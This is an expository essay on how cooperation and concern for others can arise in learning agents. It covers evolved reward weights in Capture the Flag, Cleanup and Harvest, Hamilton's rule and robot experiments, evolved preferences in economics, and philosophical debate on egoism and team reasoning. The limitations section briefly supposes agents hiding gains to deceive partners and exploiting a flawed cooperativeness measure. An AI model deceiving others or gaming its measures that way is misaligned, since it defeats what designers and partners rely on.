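Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind applied the two loops to a team game in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018). They trained agents to play Capture the Flag in the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams of two each try to carry the other's flag back to their own base, and players can tag opponents to send them back to their starting area. The team with more captures after five minutes wins.

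A match lasts 4,500 steps, and agents that received a reward only for the final result learned nothing. Jaderberg and colleagues therefore gave each agent an internal reward for 13 events in the game, including captures by the agent itself, by its teammate and by its opponents. Each event had its own weight. An outer loop called population-based training adjusted the weights while the agents learned:

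1. Thirty agents play thousands of matches in parallel. The training program draws teammates and opponents of similar skill from the population.
2. Each agent updates its policy to raise its own internal reward.
3. From the results, the program estimates each agent's skill and periodically compares pairs of agents.
4. An agent that does clearly worse than the other copies its policy, reward weights and learning settings.
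5. The program changes each copied value by 20% up or down with a probability of 5%, then leaves the agent to learn for 1,000 matches before changing it again.

The inner loop raises the agent's internal reward, and the outer loop raises the probability that its team wins. Unlike a search that trains every candidate from scratch, this method keeps what the agents have already learned, and the weights can change as the agents improve. The weight on picking up the enemy flag was large early in training and fell later, while the reward for tagging opponents and the penalty for opponents' captures doubled. Following a teammate became very common midway through training and then mostly disappeared. Agents defended their home base more often towards the end, as the penalty for opponents' captures grew.

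Jaderberg and colleagues compared evolved weights with the game's standard points, which give a player 6 for its own capture and 5 for its teammate's. They tested pairs of agents on a version without opponents, where partners only carry flags home. Agents with the same network design and population method scored 14 flags per match when trained on the standard points and 23 when trained on evolved weights. The full system, which added a network that worked at two timescales, scored 37.

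The agents also worked with partners they had not trained with, unlike the Hanabi and Overcooked teams that trained only with copies of themselves. In a tournament with 40 people, pairs of agents captured an average of 16 more flags per match than pairs of humans. The only humans who beat a pair of agents had an agent as their teammate.

Selection had limited room to produce concern for teammates. Each agent started with positive weights on its teammate's successes and negative weights on its opponents', and changing a weight by 20% can't reverse its sign. Both members of a team also win or lose together, so a weight that makes an agent help its teammate capture flags tends to raise that agent's own fitness. In a social dilemma, by contrast, helping the group can lower the helper's fitness.

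### Why generous weights die out under random matching

Suppose that fitness is an agent's own payoff in the prisoner's dilemma used earlier (3 for mutual cooperation, 5 for exploiting, 0 for being exploited, 1 for mutual defection). Agents with a weight above 0.4 on their partner's gain learn to cooperate with everyone, and agents with a weight below 0.2 learn to defect. If a share p of the population cooperates and partners meet at random, the average payoffs are

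cooperator: 3p  defector: 5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p

Defectors earn 1 + p more than cooperators, where p is the share of cooperators. This advantage is positive for every p, so selection removes the generous weights, even though a population of cooperators earns three times as much as a population of defectors.

In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton showed how helping can spread despite its cost. It spreads when

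rb − c > 0

where c is the fitness that the helper loses, b is the fitness that the recipient gains, and r is their relatedness. Relatedness measures how much more likely than chance the recipient is to carry the helper's trait. If helping costs 1 and brings the recipient 4, it spreads when r is above one quarter, because enough of the benefit goes to other carriers. The pairing of like with like is called assortative matching, or assortment, and kinship is only one cause of it.

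The payoff table shows how much assortment cooperation needs. Suppose that an agent meets its own type with probability r and otherwise meets a random member of the population. A cooperator then meets a cooperator with probability r + (1 − r)p, and a defector meets a cooperator with probability (1 − r)p. The average payoffs are

cooperator: 3[r + (1 − r)p]

defector: 1 + 4(1 − r)p

and the cooperator's lead is

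3r − 1 − (1 − r)p

When cooperators are very rare (p close to 0), they earn more than defectors if r > 1/3. When almost everyone cooperates (p close to 1), their lead over defectors approaches 4r − 2, so cooperators can resist a few defectors if r > 1/2.

| r | Rare cooperator earns (defectors earn 1) | Rare defector earns (cooperators earn 3) | Result of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | All defect |
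| 0.25 | 0.75 | 4 | All defect |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.4 | One third cooperate |
| 0.6 | 1.8 | 2.6 | All cooperate |

At r = 0.4, both types earn 1.8 when one third of the population cooperates. The share of cooperators rises when it is below one third and falls when it is above.

There are two thresholds because the cost of cooperating depends on the partner. It is 1 against a defector and 2 against a cooperator. For other payoffs, cooperators can invade when r > (P − S)/(R − S) and resist invasion when r > (T − R)/(T − P). The second formula also gives the chance of meeting again above which cooperation is worthwhile against a partner who never forgives. The two cases match because a defector in a sorted population sometimes meets a cooperator and otherwise meets another defector, just as a defector in repeated play exploits its partner once and then faces mutual defection.

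### Robots that could share their food

*A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (Waibel, Floreano and Keller, 2011) tested the rule on simulated robots because biologists can rarely measure the costs and benefits of helping in real animals. Eight robots had to find food items and push them to a white wall. After each delivery, a robot either kept the item's value, c, or split a value of b equally among the other seven. If a robot could keep 1 point or give away 4, the cost-benefit ratio c/b was 0.25.

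Each robot's 33 genes set the 33 connection weights of the small neural network that controlled it. The robots did not learn during their lives. Every generation had 200 groups, and a robot's chance of passing on its genes was proportional to its own fitness. Waibel and colleagues varied relatedness (r) by changing how many robots in a group were clones. Groups of eight identical robots had r = 1, groups of eight unrelated robots had r = 0, and mixed groups had values near 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. They combined these five levels with five cost-benefit ratios and ran each combination 20 times for 500 generations.

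Sharing evolved whenever r was greater than c/b and almost disappeared whenever r was smaller. At the lowest c/b, 0.01, robots shared nearly all their food in every population with related groups and almost none in populations with unrelated groups. Where r equalled c/b, the average share stayed near its starting level of one half but drifted widely from run to run, as expected under the rule for a trait that selection neither favours nor opposes.

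The match held even though the robots broke some of the original rule's assumptions. The rule assumes that mutations have small effects and that genes act independently, but single mutations often changed the robots' performance by more than a quarter, and a mutation's effect often depended on other genes. Reciprocity could not explain the sharing, since the robots looked identical and could not remember past encounters. However, the costs and benefits did not depend on what other robots did, so there was one threshold rather than the two found in the prisoner's dilemma.

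An earlier experiment resembles the choice between individual and team rewards more closely. In *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, a small token that one robot could push gave 1 point to that robot, while a large token that needed at least two robots gave 1 point to every member of a group of ten. When only large tokens were available, robots evolved to push them together. When both kinds were available, according to the review *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, unrelated robots turned to the small tokens and related robots kept pushing the large ones. Among unrelated robots, then, the group reward produced cooperation only when no individual reward was available.

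*Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* paired robots that could not remember the past. Over 500 generations, robots paired with their own clones evolved to help often. Robots with unrelated partners evolved to avoid helping, so they helped less than they would have by accident.

### Where assortment comes from

Family is the simplest source. Suppose each child copies a trait from one of its two parents at random. If the trait is rare, a child that has it usually has only one parent with it, so a sibling shares the trait with probability one half. Alger and Weibull (2013) note in *Homo Moralis* that the argument works equally well for genes and for values that parents teach.

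Social groups can also produce assortment, even when nobody can see anyone else's preferences. Alger and Weibull describe business students who found firms in pairs after graduating. A teacher in one school changes the ethics course, which influences 40 of the 100 students in the class on average. If half of all partnerships form between classmates, the index of assortativity, which plays the role of r, is

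39/99 × 1/2 ≈ 0.2

This is too low for pure cooperators to spread in the payoff table. If the students can see which school a partner attended, selection can act separately on how they treat classmates and outsiders. The index rises to 39/99, or about 0.39, within a school and is 0 between schools. The new ethics can therefore spread among classmates while selfishness prevails in dealings with outsiders.

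Group selection works through assortment as well. Suppose that there are two groups of ten, and every member plays the prisoner's dilemma once with each of the other nine:

| | Cooperator earns | Defector earns |
|---|---|---|
| Group with 9 cooperators and 1 defector | 24 | 45 |
| Group with 1 cooperator and 9 defectors | 0 | 13 |
| Average over both groups | 21.6 | 16.2 |

Defectors earn more than cooperators within each group, but cooperators earn more on average across both groups because most of them are in the productive group. The degree of sorting is r = 0.6. If the groups stayed the same, defectors would multiply within each one and the cooperators' advantage would shrink. Group selection therefore needs something that keeps sorting the groups, such as new groups founded by members of successful ones.

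Individuals can also sort themselves by choosing their partners. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) finds that selection then favours a preference for one's own type combined with a concern for what is best for the pair, because individuals with these preferences seek each other out and play efficiently together. When types are hidden, only a strong bias towards one's own kind, which the paper calls parochialism, is enough. This parochialism resembles the coalitions in Baker's Oasis game, where two agents cooperated by keeping a third away from the food.

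### What economists find when preferences evolve

The economists Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari proposed in 1992 that preferences could evolve. Individuals act to satisfy their preferences, and the material payoffs of those actions determine which preferences spread. This "indirect evolutionary approach" has the same structure as the two loops, except that the individuals usually play an equilibrium instead of learning by trial and error.

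Alger and Weibull used it to find which preferences resist newcomers when nobody can see anyone else's. Write π(x, y) for a player's own payoff when it plays x and its partner plays y. The preference they identified is

u(x, y) = (1 − κ) π(x, y) + κ π(x, x)

π(x, y) represents ordinary self-interest. π(x, x) is the payoff the player would get if its partner also chose x, so it measures how good an action would be if everyone chose it. Alger and Weibull call people with this preference *homo moralis* and κ their degree of morality. Their main theorem is that, under mild conditions, selection favours κ equal to the index of assortativity. Players with this κ already act as a rare newcomer would need to act to earn the most, so no newcomer can do better against them. Under random matching the index is 0, so selection favours pure self-interest.

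In the prisoner's dilemma used here, players with κ up to 1/4 always defect, and players with κ of 2/3 or more always cooperate. Players between these limits cooperate with probability (4κ − 1)/(1 + κ), which is about 43% at κ = 0.4. The limits differ from 1/3 and 1/2 because players may now cooperate some of the time. At r = 0.55, for example, a population of cooperators resists players who always defect, but a newcomer that cooperates 90% of the time earns 3.03, compared with 3 for the cooperators.

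The limits of 1/4 and 2/3 match the earlier thresholds for a weighted reward, since weights of 0.2 and 0.4 on the partner's gain are 1/4 and 2/3 of the corresponding weights on one's own. In this game, morality and concern for the partner therefore lead to cooperation at the same thresholds.

A fully moral player and one who cares about its partner can also behave differently. In an example that the economist Ariel Rubinstein suggested to Alger and Weibull, two players each choose A or B. If they choose the same, both get nothing. If they differ, the one that chose A gets 2 and the one that chose B gets 1. A fully moral player chooses at random, because that would work best if everyone did it. Suppose this player visits a place where everyone plays A. A selfish visitor and a visitor who cares about the host would both choose B, earning 1 and giving the host 2. The moral visitor still chooses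 at random, so both it and its host get half as much on average. Selection under assortment can thus produce players who follow a rule that often benefits their partners, without caring what those partners actually get.

#### When others can see the preferences

The result changes if players know each other's preferences, because a player's preferences then affect how their partner responds. In their review *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, Alger and Weibull (2018) conclude that self-interest is unstable in virtually all games under this condition, even when partners meet at random.

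One model, which Helmut Bester and Güth published in 1998, shows how this can favour generosity. Each player chooses a contribution, and the payoff for contributing x when the partner contributes y is

π(x, y) = (b − x)x + cxy

For positive c, each player's contribution makes it worthwhile for the other to contribute more. If the weights on both players' payoffs add up to 1, the weight on the partner's payoff that resists all others is

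w = c/2

If b = 1 and c = 0.5, then w = 0.25. Two selfish players contribute 0.667 each and earn 0.444 each. If one generous player with this weight enters the population, it contributes 0.727, and its selfish partner responds by raising its own contribution to 0.682. The generous player then earns 0.446 and its partner earns 0.465. But most selfish players meet other selfish players and still earn 0.444, so the generous weight spreads.

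When c is negative, a player that contributes more makes its partner contribute less, and the stable weight is also negative. Selection then favours spite, because a spiteful player contributes less and its partner makes up part of the difference.

Visible aggression can spread in the same way. Consider a contest where two fighters each lose 1, two players who yield get 2 each, and a fighter facing a player who yields gets 4 while the other gets 0. Rational partners back down from a player known always to fight. Alger and Weibull's review describes a stable population for such games in which selfish players and committed fighters coexist. With these payoffs, 10 of every 13 players are fighters and each type earns about 0.15 on average, although everyone would get 2 if all yielded. Visible preferences therefore help generosity spread only in games where partners respond to it by helping.

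### Evolved rewards in Cleanup and Harvest

*Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) applied these ideas to agents that learn. It used the five-agent versions of Cleanup and Harvest, where Hughes and colleagues had shown that a hand-designed aversion to inequality could sustain cooperation. Wang and colleagues wanted to evolve such a reward without specifying its form in advance.

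Each agent learned from the sum of its own gain and an intrinsic reward u:

r_i(total) = r_i + u_i, with u_i = vᵀ max(0, Wᵀf_i + b)

A small neural network with two hidden units, called the reward network, computes the intrinsic reward. Its input f_i lists a running total of each of the five agents' recent gains, with agent i's own total always first. W holds each unit's weights on these five inputs, b shifts the point at which a unit becomes active, and v sets how much each unit adds to or subtracts from the reward. Selection adjusts the 14 numbers in W, b and v.

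The running total for agent j is

e_j(t) = 0.975 e_j(t − 1) + r_j(t)

so an apple counts in full at first and then fades by 2.5% per step. Added up over all later steps, one apple contributes 1/(1 − 0.975) = 40 to the input. If the network pays 0.01 per step for each point in a neighbour's total, a neighbour's apple is eventually worth 0.4 to the agent, before discounting.

#### Five versions of the experiment

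Wang and colleagues kept a population of 50 policies and drew five at a time to play episodes of 1,000 steps. They varied which policies played together and how they scored the reward networks for selection.

Random matchmaking could group any five agents. Assortative matchmaking ranked agents by how cooperative they had been and grouped those of similar rank. In Cleanup, the ranking was based on how many steps an agent had spent cleaning in its last episode. In Harvest, agents that earned less than their group's average ranked as more cooperative.

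In the individual scheme, each agent had its own reward network, and selection scored the agent and its network by the agent's own return. The shared scheme separated policies from reward networks:

1. The program draws five policies and one reward network, and all five agents use that network for the episode.
2. Each agent updates its policy using its own gains plus the output of the shared network.
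3. Selection scores each policy by its own agent's return.
4. It scores the reward network by the total return of all five agents.
5. Policies that score poorly copy better policies, and reward networks that score poorly copy better reward networks.

Each fitness score was a moving average over many episodes, and each new copy learned for 4 million steps before it was subject to selection. Mutation could raise or lower a number in the reward network by 0.1, so a weight on others' gains could become positive or negative, which was impossible in Capture the Flag.

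| Matchmaking | Reward network | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | Total near 0 | Total near 400 |
| Random | One per agent | No better | Moderately better |
| Assortative | None | No better | No better |
| Assortative | One per agent | Very high | Very high |
| Random | One shared by the group | As high as with assortment | As high as with assortment |

In Harvest, the group gathers a total of 400 when every agent picks apples as fast as it can. The shared network matched the hand-designed inequity aversion of Hughes and colleagues.

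When agents have individual reward networks, random matchmaking does not group similar networks together. An agent whose network rewards it for others' apples goes to clean the river while the other four eat, and selection removes its network from the population because its own return is low. Assortative matchmaking groups agents that clean with others that clean, so the network's benefits go to agents with similar networks. Biologists call a similar mechanism a green beard, after a hypothetical gene that gives its carriers both a green beard and a tendency to help others who have one.

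Sorting agents that lacked reward networks had no effect, even though cleaning then led to more cooperative partners in later episodes. This is probably partly because each policy update still rewarded an agent for its own apples within the episode, which taught it to leave the river. Wang and colleagues conclude that the agents needed both the social input to their rewards and cooperative partners.

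The shared scheme creates perfect assortment for the reward networks but not for the policies. A network always plays with copies of itself, so a generous one never loses to a selfish one in the same episode. Its fitness is also the group's total, which makes the outer loop resemble training on a team reward. In the inner loop, each agent still receives its own gain in full, which should reduce the credit assignment problem. The experiment shows that selection for group success can find a reward that makes individual learners cooperate, but not that cooperation evolves from selection on each agent's own success alone.

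#### What the evolved rewards looked like

The best networks differed between the games. In Cleanup, one of the two entries in v evolved to nearly zero, so the network used only one unit. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a simple reward for seeing other agents earn rewards, which makes sense because cleaning grows apples for everyone.

In Harvest, both entries were large and had opposite signs. Such a network can reward gains up to a point and penalise them beyond it. As an illustration, let S be a weighted sum of the agents' recent gains and let

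u = 0.1 max(0, S) − 0.3 max(0, S − 10)

The reward rises until S reaches 10 and then falls twice as steeply. This shape would discourage agents from stripping the apples too quickly. Wang and colleagues suggest that Harvest needed the more complex network to keep other agents from overusing the apples.

The weights in W were positive but otherwise arbitrary. Partners changed at random in every episode, so an agent's second input could represent any agent, and there was no selective advantage in treating particular inputs differently. The evolved reward therefore reflected the group's gains but did not distinguish a loyal partner from an exploiter.

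In Harvest, agents with the shared network earned very similar amounts and fined each other less than agents with individual networks did. In Cleanup, equality was lower and less stable even when the group did well, because some agents cleaned while others ate.

Wang and colleagues also tried replacing recent gains with each agent's forecast of its future gains. This version did better than no network, but it generally did worse and was less stable than the version based on past gains. Forecasts become useful only after agents have learned to predict their returns, while actual gains are available from the start.

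They propose two reasons why evolved rewards help. First, the reward turns a delayed harm into immediate feedback, much as the thirst penalty did for the simulated animal. Hughes and colleagues gave the same reason for inequity aversion. Second, the reward network gives agents information about how others are doing, which can support fairness and other forms of cooperation.

#### Limits and later developments

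Every agent in these experiments knew exactly what every other agent gained. Wang and colleagues assumed this to study selection separately from signal quality, and they suggest adding noise or even deception in later work. An agent that could hide its apples would look poor, and partners with a Cleanup-style network would gain nothing from the apples it hid, so the evolved reward would stop tracking what it was selected to track.

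The assortative version depends on a measure of cooperativeness that researchers design for each game, and agents could learn to exploit a bad one. In Harvest, agents that earn less than average rank as cooperative, even if they earn less because they play badly.

It is also unclear whether these agents could resist outsiders. In the shared scheme, no agent faced a partner with a different reward network, so there was no selection or learning pressure to guard against one. A reward that responds equally to everyone's gains leaves its agents as exploitable as a fixed weight does, and selection on individual returns would favour a selfish newcomer's network.

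Gemp and colleagues' later method, D3C, learns the weights without a large population, but it replaces reproductive success with a measure of group welfare that the designers chose. An outer loop can find weights that designers would not have guessed, but someone still decides whose success it counts. An evolved reward is also still a training signal. Even if it gives weight to other agents' rewards, whether the agent comes to care about those agents depends on what it learns from that signal.

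## Whether working for a shared reward is self-interest

Shared, weighted and evolved rewards can all lead an agent to help others, but in each case the help raises the agent's own reward. A sceptic can conclude that the agent is only serving itself. For a team reward, the argument runs as follows:

1. Each agent acts to get as much of its own reward as it can.
2. An agent that acts only to get as much of its own reward as it can is self-interested.
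3. Under a team reward, each agent's own reward is the same number as the group's.
4. So an agent that helps a teammate is self-interested, and the teammate's gain matters to it only as a way to raise that number.

Premise 3 is true by definition. Premise 1 may be false, since training can strengthen a behaviour without giving the agent the aim of earning reward, but the sceptic's case is strongest if it is true. If we grant premise 1, the argument depends on premise 2, which raises the question of what makes a reward an agent's "own".

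### One controller with many bodies

The mathematics of team rewards seems to support the sceptic. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* explains that if every agent sees the full state, a team with one reward faces the same problem as a single learner that chooses everyone's actions. The learner finds the best joint action for each state, and each agent carries out its part. AlphaStar, which played StarCraft II, used one central agent to control all its units. On this view, the team is a single agent, so no member could put another's good first, just as a person's left hand is not being generous when it bandages the right.

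The equivalence weakens when agents see different things. Suppose two agents each choose between two actions at three successive steps, and each receives one of two possible observations between steps. Each agent can then face 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 histories, so it has 2⁷ = 128 policies, and the pair has 128² = 16,384. A controller that sees both agents' observations can face 21 histories with four joint actions at each, so it has 4²¹, or about 4.4 trillion, policies. The pair can carry out only a tiny fraction of these, because neither agent can react to something that only its teammate has seen.

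Researchers can still reduce the team's problem to a single-agent one. *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs* (2024) describes the dominant approach, in which a central planner directs all the agents while they train to act separately. But once the agents act on their own observations, they have no planner, and each may misjudge what the others will do.

The equivalence also covers only which behaviour earns the highest reward. Two surgeons who are paid solely by how many of their patients survive fit the same model, and a planner could write the best joint schedule for them. But they would still be two people, and one of them might be exhausted. The model has a single reward function with no term for how either surgeon fares, so the absence of separate interests from the model is not evidence that the surgeons have none.

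### A goal of one's own and a goal about oneself

Premise 2 resembles psychological egoism, the theory that each person's only ultimate aim is their own welfare. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism*, few major philosophers have held this view, and most reject it largely because of arguments that Joseph Butler published in 1726.

One argument for egoism is that every motive I act on is mine. In his essay *Psychological Egoism*, the philosopher Joel Feinberg replied that this is true but doesn't show that my motives are selfish, because selfishness depends on what a motive aims at, not on who has it.

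"Own reward" is ambiguous in the same way. It can mean the number that trains the agent or a measure of how well things go for the agent. Suppose an agent's reward counts only its partner's gain. If it cooperates with a defector in the prisoner's dilemma, it gains 0 but receives a training reward of 5, which is its partner's gain. By premise 2, this agent is exactly as self-interested as one trained only on its own gains.

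The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) compares a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save others with one who pushes somebody else onto it. If doing what one most wants is enough to make an act selfish, both are equally selfish. Egoism is then true by definition, and no observation could refute it.

Butler himself argued that people take pleasure in something only if they already want it. Someone who enjoys playing hockey must already want to play, and someone who enjoys helping must already want others to do well. The egoist can answer that the helper wants only to be the one who helps, perhaps because helping gives a feeling of power.

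A close parallel in reward design is the difference reward, which counts only what an agent itself adds to the team's total. It favours the same behaviour as the team reward, but an agent that wanted what the difference reward measures would want to cause its teammate's success, and would gain nothing from success that happened without its help.

Feinberg's essay also lists two other arguments for egoism. The first is that people often deceive themselves about their motives, so any motive that looks altruistic might really be selfish. The second is that adults use rewards and punishments to teach children to behave well, which suggests that morality rests on self-interest. The second argument comes closest to describing trained agents, because reward shaped all of their tendencies during training.

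The Stanford Encyclopedia answers that a desire's origin doesn't settle what the desire is for. The soldier may have come to care about others because caring once benefited him, yet when he throws himself on the grenade, he wants the others to live. A defender of egoism would have to show that such desires soon fade once they no longer serve the person's own welfare, and the encyclopedia notes that evidence for this has not been forthcoming. In an agent that is still learning, training under the new reward could erode its concern for others, so a fair test would turn learning off before changing the reward.

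The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson gave a different reply, based on parental care. An egoistic parent helps a child after noticing its distress, feeling pain at it, and believing that helping is the best way to end the pain. If each of these three steps works 95% of the time, the whole chain works about 86% of the time. A parent that simply wants the child to do well needs fewer steps, so selection should favour that motive, alone or alongside the egoistic one. Critics point out that a direct desire might also be weak, and that a longer chain could still produce more care if the pain were intense. The argument makes it plausible that selection could produce concern for others as such, but does not show that it did.

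### Sympathy and commitment

The economist Amartya Sen drew a related distinction between sympathy and commitment in his 1977 essay "Rational Fools". For Sen, a person has sympathy when the welfare of others affects their own, as when knowing about torture makes them sick. A person shows commitment when knowing about it doesn't make them personally worse off, but they think it is wrong and are ready to act against it.

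A positive reward weight looks like sympathy, since it makes one agent's reward depend on another's gain. Sen called behaviour based on sympathy "in an important sense egoistic", because the sympathetic person takes pleasure in the other's pleasure. But Peacock (2019) argues in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy* that this does not mean the person helps in order to get that pleasure. The goal could be to make the other better off, with the pleasure as a side effect. A positive weight likewise doesn't settle whether an agent helps for the sake of its own reward or to make the other better off.

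Sympathy in Sen's sense also requires awareness of the other person's welfare. Peacock notes that a person does not count as sympathetic if their mood improves because of a false belief about a friend's good fortune. When B collects a resource out of A's sight, a team reward raises A's reward too, but A learns nothing about how B is doing, so the shared reward does not give A any concern for B.

Peacock concludes that commitment differs from sympathy in the reason for a choice, not in how much welfare the chooser expects from it. The sceptic's argument excludes commitment because premise 1 already assumes that agents act only for reward.

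### Reasoning as "we"

*Theories of Team Agency* (Gold and Sugden, 2007) describes reasoning that starts from "What should we do?" rather than "What should I do?", the question each individual asks in the theories considered so far. Its main example is a game called Hi-Lo, in which two players each choose "high" or "low". In one version, each player gets 2 if both choose high, 1 if both choose low, and nothing if their choices differ.

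The players' interests agree completely, and in experiments the overwhelming majority choose high. Yet ordinary game theory can't show that they should. Each player does best by matching the other's choice, and neither can predict that choice just by assuming that both are rational.

The same problem can survive a team reward. Gold and Sugden show this with a prisoner's dilemma that has the same group payoffs as the earlier example of a coordination problem: 8 if both players cooperate, 6 if both defect and 5 if only one cooperates. A player who expects defection still does best to defect. A team reasoner works through different steps:

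1. We are a group, and each of us sees it as one.
2. Each of us wants the group's payoff to be as high as possible.
3. Mutual cooperation gives the highest group payoff.
4. So I should do my part, which is to cooperate.

The reasoning requires the players to know this about each other. Each player takes its part of the best joint plan, as in the central planner's solution, but works the plan out alone.

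Team reasoning therefore challenges the sceptic's picture of an individual who pursues an individual reward. The economist Ken Binmore answers that if someone cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma, the stated payoffs were wrong, because correct payoffs already include everything the player cares about. Gold and Sugden reply that the payoffs may be correct for a player acting as an individual and still not apply to a player acting as part of a group.

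Experiments don't settle whether people reason as a team. Between 40% and 50% of people typically cooperate in anonymous prisoner's dilemmas played once for money, which fits a mixture of individual and team reasoners but also fits altruism. Hi-Lo is better evidence for team reasoning, because both players always get the same payoff, so a dislike of inequality can't explain why people choose high. But Gold and Sugden acknowledge that theories in which players are imperfectly rational can explain that choice.

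Theorists also disagree about what a team reasoner owes to people outside the team's way of thinking. For the economist Michael Bacharach, someone who identifies with a group pursues its goal even if some members don't. Suppose that each player thinks as "we" with probability ω and otherwise defects. With the group payoffs above, a plan in which every "we" thinker cooperates gives the group more than mutual defection when

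8ω² + 10ω(1 − ω) + 6(1 − ω)² > 6

which holds when ω > 1/2. For Sugden, a team reasoner stands ready to do its part but needs assurance that the others will do theirs.

The theorists also define the group's goal in different ways. Gold explains in *Team Reasoning* that many papers use the average of the members' payoffs, which allows a plan to sacrifice one member for the rest. Sugden instead proposes mutual advantage, under which every member must end up with more than it could guarantee itself alone. In the Checkers game described earlier, the agent that eats a lemon ends with −1 and could have had 0 by eating nothing. Maximising the average requires it to eat the lemon, but mutual advantage does not.

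Team reasoning is not altruism either, because a team reasoner need not want any particular member to do well, and a team can pursue its goal in ways that harm everyone outside it. The sceptic could fairly call this group self-interest.

### A win and a sum of gains

Designers use "shared reward" for two quantities. One is a single group result, such as whether the team wins, with every member getting 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The other is the sum of individual gains, such as the total number of apples a group picks.

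A shared reward for winning does not change when a teammate does better or worse, as long as the result is the same. Suppose a Capture the Flag team wins two matches. In one, a player scores freely, and in the other, opponents keep sending that player back to the start. The reward is the same for both matches. If the shared reward is instead the total number of apples the agents collect, it rises by 1 when a teammate collects 3 apples instead of 2, unless another agent collects one fewer.

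Some rewards fall in between. In hide-and-seek, a hider's reward depends on whether seekers can see its teammate, which is a fact about the teammate but a poor measure of how well it is doing. In the StarCraft experiments with COMA, a teammate's lost health lowered the reward, but only as a penalty that damage to the enemy could offset.

If winning is also good for the teammates, as a defender of result rewards might say, then whatever helps the team win during training also helps the teammates, and whatever hurts one hurts the other. The reward therefore never strengthens concern for a teammate over concern for winning.

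A sum includes each teammate's gain, but only as an interchangeable part of the total. An agent that wanted only a high total would not mind if one teammate's five apples went to another. Gold cites the philosopher John Rawls's objection that utilitarianism, which also maximises a sum, neglects the separateness of persons. To care about a particular teammate's gain, an agent also has to observe that gain separately. If it sees only the total, it can't tell whose gain has changed, whereas the evolved reward networks in Cleanup and Harvest received each agent's recent gains as separate inputs.

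Premise 2 is therefore wrong about both kinds of shared reward. An agent that aims at a team win helps its teammates as a means to winning, but the win is not the agent's own welfare. An agent that aims at the sum of the team's rewards counts its own gain as only one part of the total, and would give it up for a larger gain to a teammate. Only the sum includes other agents' outcomes, which the agent could come to value.

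### Four cases that separate the motives

The three motives from the orchard example (raising the team's score, trading favours and valuing the neighbour's outcome) can produce identical behaviour on an ordinary day. They come apart in four cases, shown here for a team whose score is the sum of its members' gains:

| Case | Wants a high team score | Trades favours | Values the teammate's outcome |
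|---|---|---|---|
| A newcomer replaces the teammate | Helps the newcomer and ignores the one who left | Helps whoever can repay | Still has a reason to help the one who left |
| The score stops counting the teammate's gains | Stops helping, unless the help also raises others' gains | Helps while the teammate can repay | Keeps helping |
| The teammate's good lowers the team score | Puts the score first | Sides with whoever can repay more | Weighs the teammate's good against the score |
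| Nobody sees the help | Helps if the score counts it | Has no reason to help | Helps |

Psychologists have run similar tests on people. C. Daniel Batson spent decades testing whether empathic concern, a feeling for someone in need, produces a motive whose ultimate goal is that person's benefit. In *Evidence for Altruism*, Batson and Shaw (1991) reviewed the early tests and argued that people have both egoistic and altruistic motives.

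#### The teammate is replaced

Suppose agent B moves to another orchard and agent C takes its place. Whether the remaining agent helps C is a poor test of self-interest, because C's apples raise the score just as B's did. A better test is whether the agent still cleans B's river, if the river is within reach, now that B's apples no longer raise the score.

Experiments with people can remove the prospect of repayment more directly. In 2001 Batson and Nadia Ahmad had women play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma after telling them that the other player had already defected, so cooperating could not bring any return. The experimenters had led some of the women to feel empathy for the other player. Almost half of these women cooperated anyway, while hardly any of the others did.

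#### The reward link is cut

An experimenter could switch off learning, leave B in place, and make clear to the agent that B's apples no longer count. Habit might keep the agent cleaning, so the test needs a new way to help, such as opening a jammed gate.

Batson's best-known experiment, published in 1981, cut a different link. Empathic people might help only to end their own distress at seeing someone suffer. In the experiment, 44 female students watched a young woman called Elaine apparently receive electric shocks and could offer to take her place. Some had been told that they could leave after two of the ten trials, and others that they would have to watch them all. To vary empathy, the researchers gave each student a questionnaire in which Elaine's values looked either similar to her own or different. The table shows the share who offered to take Elaine's place:

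| | Elaine seems different (low empathy) | Elaine seems similar (high empathy) |
|---|---|---|
| Must watch all the shocks | 64% | 82% |
| Can leave after two | 18% | 91% |

When leaving was easy, only 18% of students with low empathy helped, as the egoistic explanation predicts. Among students with high empathy, 91% helped, at least as many as when leaving was hard. Each group had only 11 students, but the gap between 18% and 91% is a difference of eight students.

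Critics objected that leaving the room might not end the distress, because the students could expect to keep thinking about Elaine. In 2009 Eric Stocks and colleagues tested this by telling some participants that a memory procedure would make them forget the person in need. Empathy still increased helping.

Another criticism returns to the idea of one controller with many bodies. Cialdini, Brown and colleagues (1997) acknowledged that Batson's hypothesis had repeatedly survived challenges from egoistic explanations, but proposed that empathic people see part of themselves in the other, so that helping is partly helping themselves. They asked people how much they would help a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. Once they accounted for how much each person felt at one with the other, empathic concern no longer predicted substantial help. However, their participants only imagined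 helping, while Batson's experiments gave people real opportunities to help.

The National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009) reports a test in which participants rated their concern for Kayla, described to different participants as a student, a child, a dog or a puppy. On a 1 to 7 scale, average concern was 4.25 for the student, 5.42 for the child, 5.22 for the dog and 4.84 for the puppy. If concern came from seeing oneself in the other, the student should have scored highest, not lowest. But the test measured concern rather than helping, and people may feel at one with someone for reasons other than similarity.

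#### The teammate's good conflicts with the team score

Suppose an agent can clean either B's stretch of river, which brings B three apples, or C's, which brings C five. Under a shared reward, an agent that wants a high score will choose C's stretch, and so will an agent that values B and C equally. The choice can therefore reveal a special attachment to B, but it can't show whether an agent that chooses C's stretch cares about the others or only about its score.

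The experimenter can distinguish equal concern from score-seeking only by introducing a harm that the score doesn't count. If the score counts only apples and the quickest route to them damages B's motors, an agent that wants a high score will take that route, but an agent that cares how B fares has a reason to take a slower one.

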